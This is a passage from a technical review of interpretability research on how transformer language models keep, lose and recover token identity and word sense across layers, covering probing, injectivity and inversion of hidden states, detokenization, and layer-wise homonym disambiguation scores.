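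The translation encoder's states changed less with each layer. The other two models showed no steady decline, which fits the idea that they first take in context and then build a prediction. PWCCA does not show whether two occurrences of "bank" move closer together, because it would measure no change if a layer halved every difference due to context and did nothing else.

### How a position can regain what it lost

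The recovery in the masked model has three possible explanations. First, a single position can gain information from the others through attention, even though information about the input can never increase for all positions taken together, since each layer receives only the output of the layer before. In "The cashier worked at the bank", early layers can copy something about "bank" to the position of "cashier", and later layers can copy it back. Second, the surrounding words narrow down what the token could be, and they are all the model has to go on when the token is masked. Third, the information may never have left, and later layers may only have made it prominent enough for the clusters to reflect it. The mutual information curves cannot distinguish between these explanations.

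In a causal model, positions before "bank" don't depend on it, so they can't hold a copy of it. The earlier text can make "bank" easier to guess, but if the vector at "bank" completely lost the distinction between "bank" and an equally plausible word such as "shop", no later layer could restore it.

The masked model's training also favors relying less on the token at first. Of the tokens selected for prediction that remain visible, half are genuine and half are random, so the model needs context to determine which are genuine. Voita and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring how much other tokens' vectors changed when attention to a given token was blocked. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in every layer of the causal model and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they retrained the causal and translation models with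 10% of input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

These objectives lead to different predictions about late convergence. In a masked model, the target for both occurrences of "bank" is "bank" itself. The last layers have to produce two vectors that both give "bank" a high score, so we would expect the vectors to move closer together, even if they still differ in directions that hardly affect that score. In a causal model, late convergence should depend on similar continuations, which could also bring two different tokens together. The translation encoder doesn't predict a token at each position, so its objective gives no reason to expect a late reversal.

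Causal training doesn't reward a model for restoring the word "bank", so restoration is unlikely to explain the late fall in distance that Scott and colleagues measured in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen.

### Reading the token with a linear map

Later studies mostly trained a linear map to recover the token from its hidden state. In the opening example, such a map would use only the first number.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained maps from BERT's hidden states back to its input vectors and looked up the nearest input vector in the same sentence. Without a trained map, the hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and the lookup's success rate then declined steadily. With a linear map, the lookup still found the right token 93% of the time at the last layer. This is easier than picking the token from the whole vocabulary,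 because the sequences averaged only 58 tokens. The input vectors also include position, which could help the lookup, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

They also measured how sensitive each hidden state was to small changes in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer and only 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the one at the same position in 30% of cases. So a token can remain easy to identify from its vector even when most of the influence on that vector comes from other tokens.

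Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained linear decoders to recover the input tokens, choosing from the whole vocabulary. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model, recovery declined gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT-2.7b, a causal model, it rose sharply, peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell.

Neither RoBERTa's steady decline nor BERT's matches the late recovery that Voita and colleagues found. Different methods may explain some of the mismatch, because a token can become more prominent in the clusters without becoming easier to recover with a linear map. RoBERTa also has an extra transformation between its last hidden state and its vocabulary scores, so part of the reconstruction may happen after the last measured state. Until someone applies both methods to the same masked model, late recovery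 is well supported for a six-layer model and uncertain for larger ones.

OPT's late decline agrees with the 2019 causal model. Its early rise can't come from added information about the token, because the embedding row already identifies the token completely. More likely, the early hidden states are in a form that is harder for the decoder to learn from. Wang and colleagues instead say that the model first enhances the information and then discards it.

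The mathematics that they use to connect recovery with mutual information also works in only one direction. If the decoder recovers a share P of the tokens, and the vocabulary has |V| equally common tokens, then on average

I ≥ P · log₂(|V| − 1) − H(P)

where H(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability P. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a recovery rate of 80%, the hidden states must hold at least 11.8 of a possible 15.6 bits about each token. (Real tokens are far from equally common, so the true figures would be lower.) A low recovery rate only weakens this guarantee. It does not show that the information is missing.

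Averages over all tokens can also hide large differences between positions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name or multi-token word, but not at other positions. Llama-2 splits "northeastern", for example, into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites such fragments with a representation of the whole word.

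A token can therefore remain readable from its vector in one context but not in another. "Wars" may become unreadable within a few layers when it ends "Star Wars", while it stays readable elsewhere. "Bank" should stay readable as an ordinary one-token word, but could become unreadable at the end of a company's name.

### Why two occurrences never meet exactly

In causal models, there is good reason to think that such "erased" information is still present. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

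The proof considers two different texts and the squared distance between their last-token vectors, as a function of the model's parameters:

1. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning very smooth, so this squared distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters keep the texts apart. If the last tokens differ, the model can simply pass their embeddings through. If the difference comes earlier, an attention head can look back at the first mismatch and copy it.
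3. Random starting parameters have zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, so any finite number of training steps preserves the result.

Two occurrences of "bank" after different texts fall under the second case in step 2, where the last tokens match but the texts differ earlier. The same argument applies to a model cut off after any layer that follows some attention, so once different preceding texts have separated the two vectors, they almost surely never coincide at a later layer. The theorem does not cover pairs such as "a pen for writing" and "a pen for pigs", which are identical up to and including "pen".

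The result does not rule out collisions constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover the causal model of Voita and colleagues. That model follows the original transformer design, which uses ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. The proof applies only to causal models, and whether masked models are injective is still open. Because the proof assumes exact real numbers and computers round, experiments are also needed.

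Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two that were identical. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical vectors. The second test compares different tokens after the same text. The first is closer to the "bank" question, although it does not single out pairs that end in the same token.

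These results still allow near convergence. The theorem rules out a distance of zero but gives no minimum, so a pair could lose 99% of its separation between the middle and last layers without contradicting it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two of the sampled texts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. These are raw Euclidean distances, so part of the growth may come from longer vectors. They also don't show how the distance between two occurrences of the same word typically changes across layers.

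### From existing to readable

If no two texts share a vector, one should be able to recover a text from its vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden states of every position at one layer. SIPIT works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one, combined with the tokens already found, reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

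In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 Small. They adjusted an artificial input vector until the model's output matched the observed state, then looked for the nearest real tokens. Their standard settings recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidates, this rose to 97.5%. Most failures involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. SIPIT made no errors on the 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, so the failures came from the search rather than from missing information.

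Both methods use the preceding tokens to identify the next one, and both can run the model any number of times. A linear probe gets only a single vector and must decode it without running the model, using the same weights for every context. This explains how Feucht and colleagues' probes can fail at the end of "northeastern" although the vector still determines the whole text up to that point. "Erasure" there means that the token is no longer in a form the probe can read.

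In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert a single last-token vector into input for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the original text. The method recovered about half of the words in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Of the six layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from 5 to 30, those around 10 to 15 gave the best results. Recovery fell as the passages grew longer, even though the vector in principle determines the whole passage. Performance collapsed when the researchers paired vectors with unrelated texts during training, so the second model was not just guessing plausible sentences.

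Noise can also easily hide small differences between vectors. SIPIT is guaranteed to work only if the error in each observed vector is less than half the smallest gap between the candidate tokens' vectors. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) used a trained inverter to recover 94% of texts from clean GPT-2 states, but none after adding noise designed to hide them. Noise that hid the text also tended to spoil the model's predictions. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave even moderate protection while keeping the predictions moderately intact.

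### What the model uses

A model may also not use information that a probe can read. In the middle layer of Mistral-7B, Bell removed the 128 directions of the hidden state in which small changes affected the loss most. This changed the next-token distribution by only 0.06 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Keeping only those 128 directions changed it by several nats. In GPT-2, the pattern was reversed. Bell did not look for token identity in the part he removed, but the Mistral result shows that a prediction can depend little on a component of the hidden state, even one in which small changes affect the loss.

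The most direct evidence on whether models could use more token identity comes from changing the architecture. A standard transformer looks up the token once, at the start. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, a study from Apple, supply it again at every layer:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l) + Σₖ αₖ(l) Mₖ(v)

As before, a(l) and m(l) are the attention and MLP outputs. Mₖ(v) is the row for token v in the kth of several extra tables, and is the same in every context. The weights αₖ(l) depend on the hidden state, and one of the tables is empty, so a layer can add almost nothing.

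Jaiswal and colleagues were motivated by the fact that a standard one-billion-parameter model barely separates some tokens. They put pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or 1847 and 1851, into the same sentences. The Euclidean distance between the two hidden states stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. The text before the two tokens is the same, so the late difference can only come from information that those positions had kept. The measurements therefore suggest that a small distinction survived the intermediate layers, although they argue that once these layers erase such a distinction, it is permanently lost.

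Supplying the token again through eight extra tables lowered the loss by 0.704 nats for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 for the most common. In the last layer, the empty table received 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common, so the model relied more on the other tables when a token's ordinary embedding was likely to be poorly trained. This doesn't prove that losing information about the token harms standard models' predictions, because the tables also add parameters and give the model more opportunities to learn about rare tokens. Either could account for some of the gain.

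TIDE should also affect the distance between two occurrences of the same token, because both receive vectors from the same rows. If their weights are similar, the model adds nearly the same vector to both, so cosine distance could fall in late layers even if the effect of context has not weakened. For a common word like "bank", this drop would probably be small, since the model adds little for common tokens.

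## How context enters in the early layers

Two occurrences of "bank" begin to differ when attention adds information from the surrounding text. Attention might add information from the nearest words first and from more distant ones only in later layers. If so, "bank" at the end of "the river bank" should have nearly the same vector in two different articles for the first few layers, and the vectors should diverge later as attention adds information from the rest of each article.

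### Cutting the context short

In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Pythia 2.8B, a causal model with 32 layers. The test was a by-product of *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study of how the model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team had noticed that the early layers hardly responded to text before the athlete's name. To see whether this held for ordinary text, they

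1. ran the model on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and saved the hidden states;
2. deleted everything before a chosen token except the last few tokens, and ran the model again on what was left;
3. subtracted the average hidden state from the two vectors for that token, and took their cosine similarity after each layer.

This compares one token in two contexts that share their nearest words.

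With five tokens of context, the median similarity was highest in the early layers. It fell gradually between layer 0 and layer 10, then roughly levelled off. It rose again at the last layer, perhaps because distant text matters less for predicting the next token. Even with ten tokens of context, the median was usually not close to 1.

High similarity in the early layers would be weak evidence on its own, because deleting any context will have little effect at first if each layer makes only a small change to the token's embedding. So the team also deleted everything except the token and the start-of-text marker. Even after layer 0, the resulting vectors were much less similar to the originals than the five-token vectors were, so the first layer was already using information from neighbouring words.

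Similarity differed greatly between kinds of token, which the median does not show. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for most tokens made of letters, lower for 23 common words such as "of" and "they", and lower still for punctuation. The team guessed that many of the letter tokens are word fragments, which the model has to join up before it can do much else with them, while common words can take in distant text sooner. Commas may collect information about a whole clause. Part of the punctuation result may be an artefact, because the model sometimes gives a full stop near the start of a text an extremely long vector, and deleting most of the context puts more full stops there.

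The five-token and ten-token curves fell over the same layers, so these results do not establish that near context enters before distant context. If text more than ten tokens back entered only after the nearby words, the ten-token curve should have stayed high for longer. Distant text may enter in the same layers but change the vector less. Near context could still enter before text a hundred tokens back, but the published curves stop at ten.

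### One fragment, two words

Word fragments depend most obviously on neighbouring tokens for their meaning. If a tokenizer splits "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", the model has to represent "or" as part of a different word in each case.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state of a word's last fragment represents the whole word. They split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats", and checked whether the last fragment's vector was closest to the input embedding of the whole word. The success rate rose after layer 4, peaked at over 80% around layer 15 and then declined. Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with, so for these they inserted the hidden state into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best,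 with a success rate of 64%, and the method failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words. The two methods peak at quite different layers, so the layer at which a word is "complete" depends partly on the method used to detect it.

The last fragment first has to find its partner. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out how GPT-2's first layer does this from its weights alone, without running the model. For one attention head, the score that token i gives to an earlier token j (before scaling and the softmax) is

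s(i, j) = (eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (beⱼᵀ + bpⱼᵀ) / σⱼ

where e is a token's embedding, p its position vector, σ the scale that layer normalisation divides by, and W and b combine the head's query and key weights. The first term depends, apart from the scaling, only on which two tokens are involved. In head 7, the token that "iens" favours most is "sap", giving "sapiens", and "Jackson" favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This term ranked genuine partners above other tokens 88% of the time in head 7, but only 29% in head 5. The terms that involve position alone favour nearby tokens.

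In GPT-2, the first words to influence "bank" are those that its embedding matches, especially nearby ones. Nothing at that point reflects what the whole sentence is about, because no earlier layer has computed it.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which components join a word's fragments. They artificially split one-token words and scored each split by the cosine similarity between the last fragment's vector and the intact word's vector at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. "Po" and "or" scored 0.91, while "err" and "or" scored 0.48. They then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Copying only the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) covered 53% of the distance on average, more than any other single component.

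The reverse experiment used pairs such as "folder" and "food", which share the first fragment, "fo". The attention outputs were nearly identical, and copying them covered 1% of the distance. Copying the MLP output of layer 1 covered 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the preceding fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already there. Turning the MLP output up or down changed the score smoothly, which is evidence against the MLP looking words up in an all-or-nothing way.

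The comparison with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" is more relevant to two occurrences of an ordinary word. The same intervention covered 6.2% of the distance for these phrases and 50.8% for split words on a matching measure, so a preceding fragment has about eight times the effect of a preceding "the" or "a" at this layer. A figure for a neighbour that changes the meaning, such as "river" before "bank", would be useful.

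The joining also takes longer in some models. Of the twelve that Busigin and Pinter tested, those with rotary position encoding needed one to five layers to cover 80% of the distance, and those that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. They suggest that the second group must first work out which token is next to which, but have not tested this. It might help to explain why GPT-2's two uses of an ambiguous word separated so little in the early layers in the data of Scott and colleagues, while those of Qwen, a rotary model, were already well apart. (The raw distances are not comparable between models, so this is only a possibility.)

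Distant text seems to interfere little with the process. Busigin and Pinter found a direction in the layer-2 vectors of isolated words that separated successful from failed splits, scoring 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The same direction scored 0.91 on other words in Wikipedia sentences, but it worked less well in deeper layers, as more context came in. These results all concern words that have a one-token form. It is not known whether naturally split words follow the same path, although Nanda and colleagues found something similar for names. In Pythia 2.8B, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathered an athlete's name at its last token, and the MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turned the name into information about the athlete's sport.

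### From neighbours to cues

A whole word like "lamb" doesn't have to be assembled from several tokens, but the model may need context to tell whether it means the meat or the animal. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that supply this context, using sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They studied two causal models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, at many points in training, and identified heads whose attention to the cue word ("marinated" or "friendly") grew as the models got better at telling senses apart.

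In these sentences the cue is always the word just before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would pass the test without responding to meaning. Rivière and Trott therefore also tested phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", which separate the cue from the noun. In the smaller model, one of the two main heads attended to the nearest word, "of", instead, and the other still attended to "friendly". Neither reliably attended to the cue when it was a verb or the subject of the sentence. In the larger model, several heads attended to the cue in all these positions. The six most consistent were in layers 1 to 6 of 24, but some heads in the last few layers also attended to the cue.

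Switching off the two heads in the small model clearly reduced how well distances between its vectors matched human judgements of meaning. In the larger model, switching off the six heads had a tiny effect, mostly in the first twelve layers, and none in the layer that matched human judgements best. Other heads presumably supply the same information. Rivière and Trott did not check whether these heads treat ambiguous words differently from others, so a head that links "marinated" to "lamb" might also link it to "pork".

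The heads show where a cue can enter, but not how much the output of each part of a layer differs between two occurrences of a word. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) measured this in BERT. For the same word in two senses, the average cosine similarity was 0.63 between attention outputs, 0.73 between activations inside the MLP and 0.86 between the outputs of whole layers. The higher similarity for whole layers makes sense, because their output still includes the layer's input, much of which the two occurrences share. But the three kinds of vector lie in different spaces, and the study gives no baseline similarity for random pairs in any of them, so the lower similarity for attention is not evidence that attention adds more information about sense than the MLP does.

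The pattern also changed with the text. In short sentences with the ambiguous word right after "The", similarity fell mainly in the upper layers. In longer sentences with the word in varying positions, the parts of the layer behaved differently from one another, and the MLP activations were least similar in the lower layers. In the short sentences, nearly all the useful context came after the word, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", so a causal model could not use it at that position. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that results about which BERT layers add context do not generalize from one kind of sentence to another.

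### Four stages, and how well they hold up

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the joining of fragments as the first of four stages that span the network. Early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, a stage they call detokenization. Middle layers build features of meaning, later layers turn these into candidates for the next token, and the last few sharpen the choice by suppressing unlikely candidates. The paper's conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls this four-stage account a hypothesis.

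The main evidence comes from experiments in which Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions overall, and the middle layers tolerated the changes best. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model tested. They also found that the share of attention going to nearby tokens was higher in early layers and fell with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B linked the last fragment of a word to the earlier ones, most strongly to the first. Probes for word sense did best in the middle layers, and neurons that promote particular next tokens began to appear around the midpoint.

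The first-layer result is weaker evidence for detokenization than it appears. Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. If so, deleting it harms the model because all later layers receive unfamiliar input, and the harm is not evidence that the layer joins tokens. Their description cannot be quite right for Pythia 2.8B, where the truncation experiment found an effect of neighbouring words after layer 0. It fits Llama-2-7B better, since Busigin and Pinter found no effect from patching any component before layer 1.

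Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to how far back a layer draws information. They sum to one, and heads with no useful information to gather often put most of their weight on the first token of the text. That would lower the share going to nearby tokens even if the head took in nothing from far away. Finally, a strict order of operations in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the model's tolerance for having those layers swapped. Lad and colleagues accept that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

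Later tests support an early joining stage, but not one at a fixed depth. Busigin and Pinter found it in the first 6–30% of layers in all twelve of their models. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test, giving models questions split into single characters. At every layer, they checked how many of the original tokens appeared among the five closest matches to any of the hidden states. The table shows the range across four sets of questions.

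| Model | Original tokens recovered at the best layer | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 |

Llama recovered more of the tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason. Gemma recovered most tokens in the early layers, whereas Llama recovered about a quarter there and most of the others only in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues then removed each original token's direction from the hidden states at its characters, starting at a chosen layer. In Llama, starting early badly damaged the answers, even though few tokens were recoverable there. Starting after the later rise in recovery made almost no difference, apparently because the model had finished using those positions. However, timing does not explain Qwen's small losses, and Yang and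 colleagues could not trace the differences between model families to any single design feature.

### When the cue arrives too late

The same problem can arise with whole words. In September 2024, Google's Gemini correctly said that there would be water at the bank a fisherman was visiting. It then said yes when asked whether he could use an ATM there. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) attributes such errors to a race. The vector at "bank" takes in the cue about fishing while the tokens of the question read from "bank". Each layer can read only what the layer before it produced, so if the question tokens read "bank" before its sense is settled, a better vector in a later layer comes too late.

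The experiments tested this on Gemma-2-9B with prompts that gave a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), mentioned a word ("I see a bank") and asked about that word. The prompts also contained up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Each prompt came with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. There were 120 question pairs about 20 ambiguous words, 741 about capital cities that the prompt said had been renamed, and 240 about the gender of people in various professions. The unrelated sentences sharply reduced accuracy on all three tasks.

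Two measurements suggested when the cue and the unrelated sentences stop influencing the answer. Decoding the last token of the prompt layer by layer showed no difference between right and wrong answers until around layer 20 of 42. Blocking attention to the cue, five layers at a time, lowered accuracy in the early layers, while blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it. Neither kind of blocking had much effect past the middle of the network.

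The question tokens could also read the cue directly, so interventions on the ambiguous word itself are more informative. Lepori and colleagues tried three:

- They copied the word's vector from a prompt without extra sentences into the same layer of a prompt with them.
- They copied the word's vector from the second half of the network into the first half, within a single prompt.
- They did the same but held the copied vector fixed through the layers in between, so that it gained nothing from extra processing.

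All three improved accuracy on every dataset, the last two by similar amounts. The vector was evidently good enough in the later layers and only needed to be available sooner.

One reason for caution is that a pair counted as solved if *any* choice of layers worked, and the second method had about 120 combinations to try. Adding random noise to the vector helped much less, even with about 200 attempts per pair, so the number of attempts does not explain the gains. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the activations, probably a far smaller change than replacing the whole vector. Inserting the vector of an unrelated word would have been a stricter test.

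These experiments, together with the punctuation results from Pythia, show that the early layers use more than the nearest few words. In the example above, "rod" is five tokens before "bank", and the cue was often much further from the question, yet blocking it still mattered in the early layers. The evidence better fits a preference for nearby words, strongest at fragments.

If the race account is right, how early the gap between two "bank" vectors opens also matters more for questions about the word than how large the gap is in the late layers. The vectors can be far apart at layer 30 and the answer still wrong, because attention had already moved information from "bank" to the question tokens by layer 20, before the gap opened.

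## Whether the senses of a word separate and then merge

The word "bank" gets different vectors even in two sentences that both use it to mean a riverside. The distance between a riverside "bank" and a financial one is therefore evidence of a difference in sense only if it is larger than the distance between two uses with the same sense. Several studies have compared these distances layer by layer, but they disagree about at which layer the difference is largest and whether it shrinks in later layers.

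A homonym, such as "bank", has unrelated meanings, while a polyseme, such as "oil" for frying or for an engine, has related ones. In *Patterns of Polysemy and Homonymy in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) collected human ratings of how similar two uses of a word were, and the ratings for polysemes lay on a continuum between identical meaning and homonymy. When they clustered vectors from BERT Large, the senses of homonyms and some kinds of polyseme separated reliably, but those of other kinds consistently did not. Homonyms alone are therefore an easier test of whether senses separate than ambiguous words in general.

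### Spread and sense separation

Suppose a model processes four sentences containing "bank", two for each sense. They form two same-sense pairs and four different-sense pairs. The table gives invented angles between the vectors for "bank" at four layers. Spread is the average angle over all six pairs, and sense separation is the different-sense angle minus the same-sense angle.

| Layer | Same-sense pairs | Different-sense pairs | Spread | Sense separation |
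|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 12° | 11.3° | 2° |
| 2 | 20° | 40° | 33.3° | 20° |
| 3 | 40° | 50° | 46.7° | 10° |
| 4 | 10° | 30° | 23.3° | 20° |

From layer 2 to layer 3, spread rises while separation halves, because uses with the same sense move apart faster than the two senses do. From layer 3 to layer 4, spread falls and separation rises. Ethayarajh's self-similarity tracks spread because it averages over all pairs of a word's occurrences. A study that compares riverside uses only with financial uses tracks the different-sense column, which also rises from layer 2 to layer 3.

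Layers 2 and 4 have the same separation in degrees, but different-sense pairs are three times as far apart as same-sense pairs at layer 4 and only twice as far apart at layer 2. Sorting the occurrences by sense would probably be easier at layer 4. The separation in degrees and the accuracy of a classifier can therefore peak at different layers.

In *Contextual Influence on Chinese Homonym Disambiguation in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ma and colleagues built sentence pairs for 64 Chinese homonyms that varied the sense, the part of speech and the rest of the sentence. In 14 Llama and Qwen models, changing the rest of the sentence widened the angle between the homonym's two representations more than changing the sense did. A large effect of context is unsurprising, because their "same context" pairs could differ by a single verb. Still, the result suggests that the average distance between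 a word's occurrences in ordinary text may mostly reflect something other than sense.

### The disambiguation score

The broadest layer-by-layer comparison of sense separation comes from Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They start from angular similarity:

AngSim(u, v) = 90° − angle between u and v

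This is 90° for vectors that point the same way and 0° for vectors at right angles. For each homonym and layer, they average it over sentence pairs with the same sense (Same) and over pairs with different senses (Cross). They then subtract a baseline from each average, which is the angular similarity of randomly chosen other words from the same sentence pairs. The disambiguation score, or D-score, is the difference between the two results:

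D = (Same − Base_same) − (Cross − Base_cross)

For example, suppose two riverside "banks" are 50° apart on average, and other words from their sentences are 75° apart. The adjusted same-sense similarity is (90 − 50) − (90 − 75) = 25. If a riverside and a financial "bank" are 65° apart, and other words from their sentences are 77° apart, the adjusted different-sense similarity is (90 − 65) − (90 − 77) = 12. The D-score is the difference, 25 − 12 = 13.

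Rearranging the formula makes the role of the baselines clearer:

D = (Same − Cross) − (Base_same − Base_cross)

The baselines remove the extra similarity between words whose sentences share a topic. This is useful because two sentences about riversides are likely to resemble each other throughout. If anisotropy only added a constant to every angular similarity at a layer, no baseline would be needed to remove it, because the constant would cancel out of Same − Cross.

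However, the D-score does not correct for scale. As with cosine distance, a large shared component can lower the score even if the difference between the senses stays the same. Timkey and van Schijndel measured average cosines between random tokens in GPT-2 that correspond to angles of about 63° after layer 8 and 27° after layer 12. The same difference between two senses would therefore give a much lower D-score at the end of the network.

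### Twenty-one models in two languages

Ma and colleagues tested 100 homonyms in each language. Half have two senses with the same part of speech, and the other half are words like "fly", which can be a noun or a verb. GPT-4o wrote ten English sentences for each sense, ChatGLM4 wrote ten Chinese ones, and linguists checked nearly all the sentences. The table gives the layer with the highest average D-score in each model. The first eleven models are bidirectional (they use text on both sides of a word), and the rest are causal. A dash marks a language that the model's tokenizer could not handle properly.

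| Model | English: best layer | English: D-score | Chinese: best layer | Chinese: D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 of 12 | 18.5 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 15 of 24 | 20.8 | – | – |
| BERT-base Chinese | – | – | 12 of 12 | 9.6 |
| BERT-base multilingual | 12 of 12 | 14.7 | 12 of 12 | 5.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11 of 12 | 11.4 | 9 of 12 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21 of 24 | 13.0 | 15 of 24 | 1.0 |
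| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 10 of 12 | 7.8 | 11 of 12 | 4.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 23 of 24 | 9.6 | 23 of 24 | 5.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 5 of 12 | 24.4 | 8 of 12 | 6.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 | 15 of 24 | 6.8 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | 6 of 12 | 18.0 | 11 of 12 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 | 6 of 12 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 of 24 | 8.4 | 16 of 24 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 15.7 | 26 of 36 | 2.5 |
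| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 | 29 of 48 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 of 16 | 14.8 | 16 of 16 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 | 23 of 28 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 | 24 of 32 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 of 28 | 15.1 | 9 of 28 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 of 36 | 14.9 | 14 of 36 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 | 10 of 28 | 6.9 |

In English, the score changes across layers differently in each of the three causal families. GPT-2's score rises from the lower layers and peaks late, at the last layer in the two largest versions. Llama 3's climbs steeply, peaks within the first quarter of the network, falls through the middle layers and has a small second peak later. Qwen2.5's peaks in the lower to middle layers and declines in the higher ones. All ten models received the same English sentences, and in every model only the words before the homonym could affect its vector, so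 the differences come from the models themselves.

(The Transformers library, which Ma and colleagues used, normally returns the last hidden state after the model's final normalisation, and this may affect the last-layer scores. But GPT-2 Small and Medium go through the same step and peak earlier.)

It's unclear which difference between the models causes the contrast. Llama and Qwen are newer than GPT-2, were trained on far more data and use rotary position encoding. Busigin and Pinter found that rotary models also join word fragments in fewer layers, which would fit an earlier peak, but the D-score data don't separate the effect of position encoding from the effects of the other differences. Size does not explain the contrast, since Llama-3.2-3B scored the same as the 8B model and the three Qwen models did not differ significantly in their best scores.

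Ma and colleagues also stress that DeBERTa-v3-large, with 434 million parameters, scored well above causal models with 7 or 8 billion. They credit this to its use of text on both sides of a word. Their example sentences suggest a simpler reason for part of the gap. In "She likes to lean against the old oak tree", a causal model can use only "She likes to" as context when it computes the vector at "lean". In a sentence about a lean stray cat, it has "The stray cat was". The words before "lean" indicate whether it is a verb or an adjective, but most of the evidence about its meaning comes later. The comparison therefore partly measures how much of the evidence each model could use.

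Homonyms whose senses differ in part of speech also almost always had higher D-scores than those whose senses share one. In English, this difference was most reliable at a layer before the D-score's peak in nearly every model. An early peak like Llama's could therefore partly reflect the difference between nouns and verbs. Separate curves for homonyms like "bank", whose two senses are both nouns, would better show whether meanings separate and then merge.

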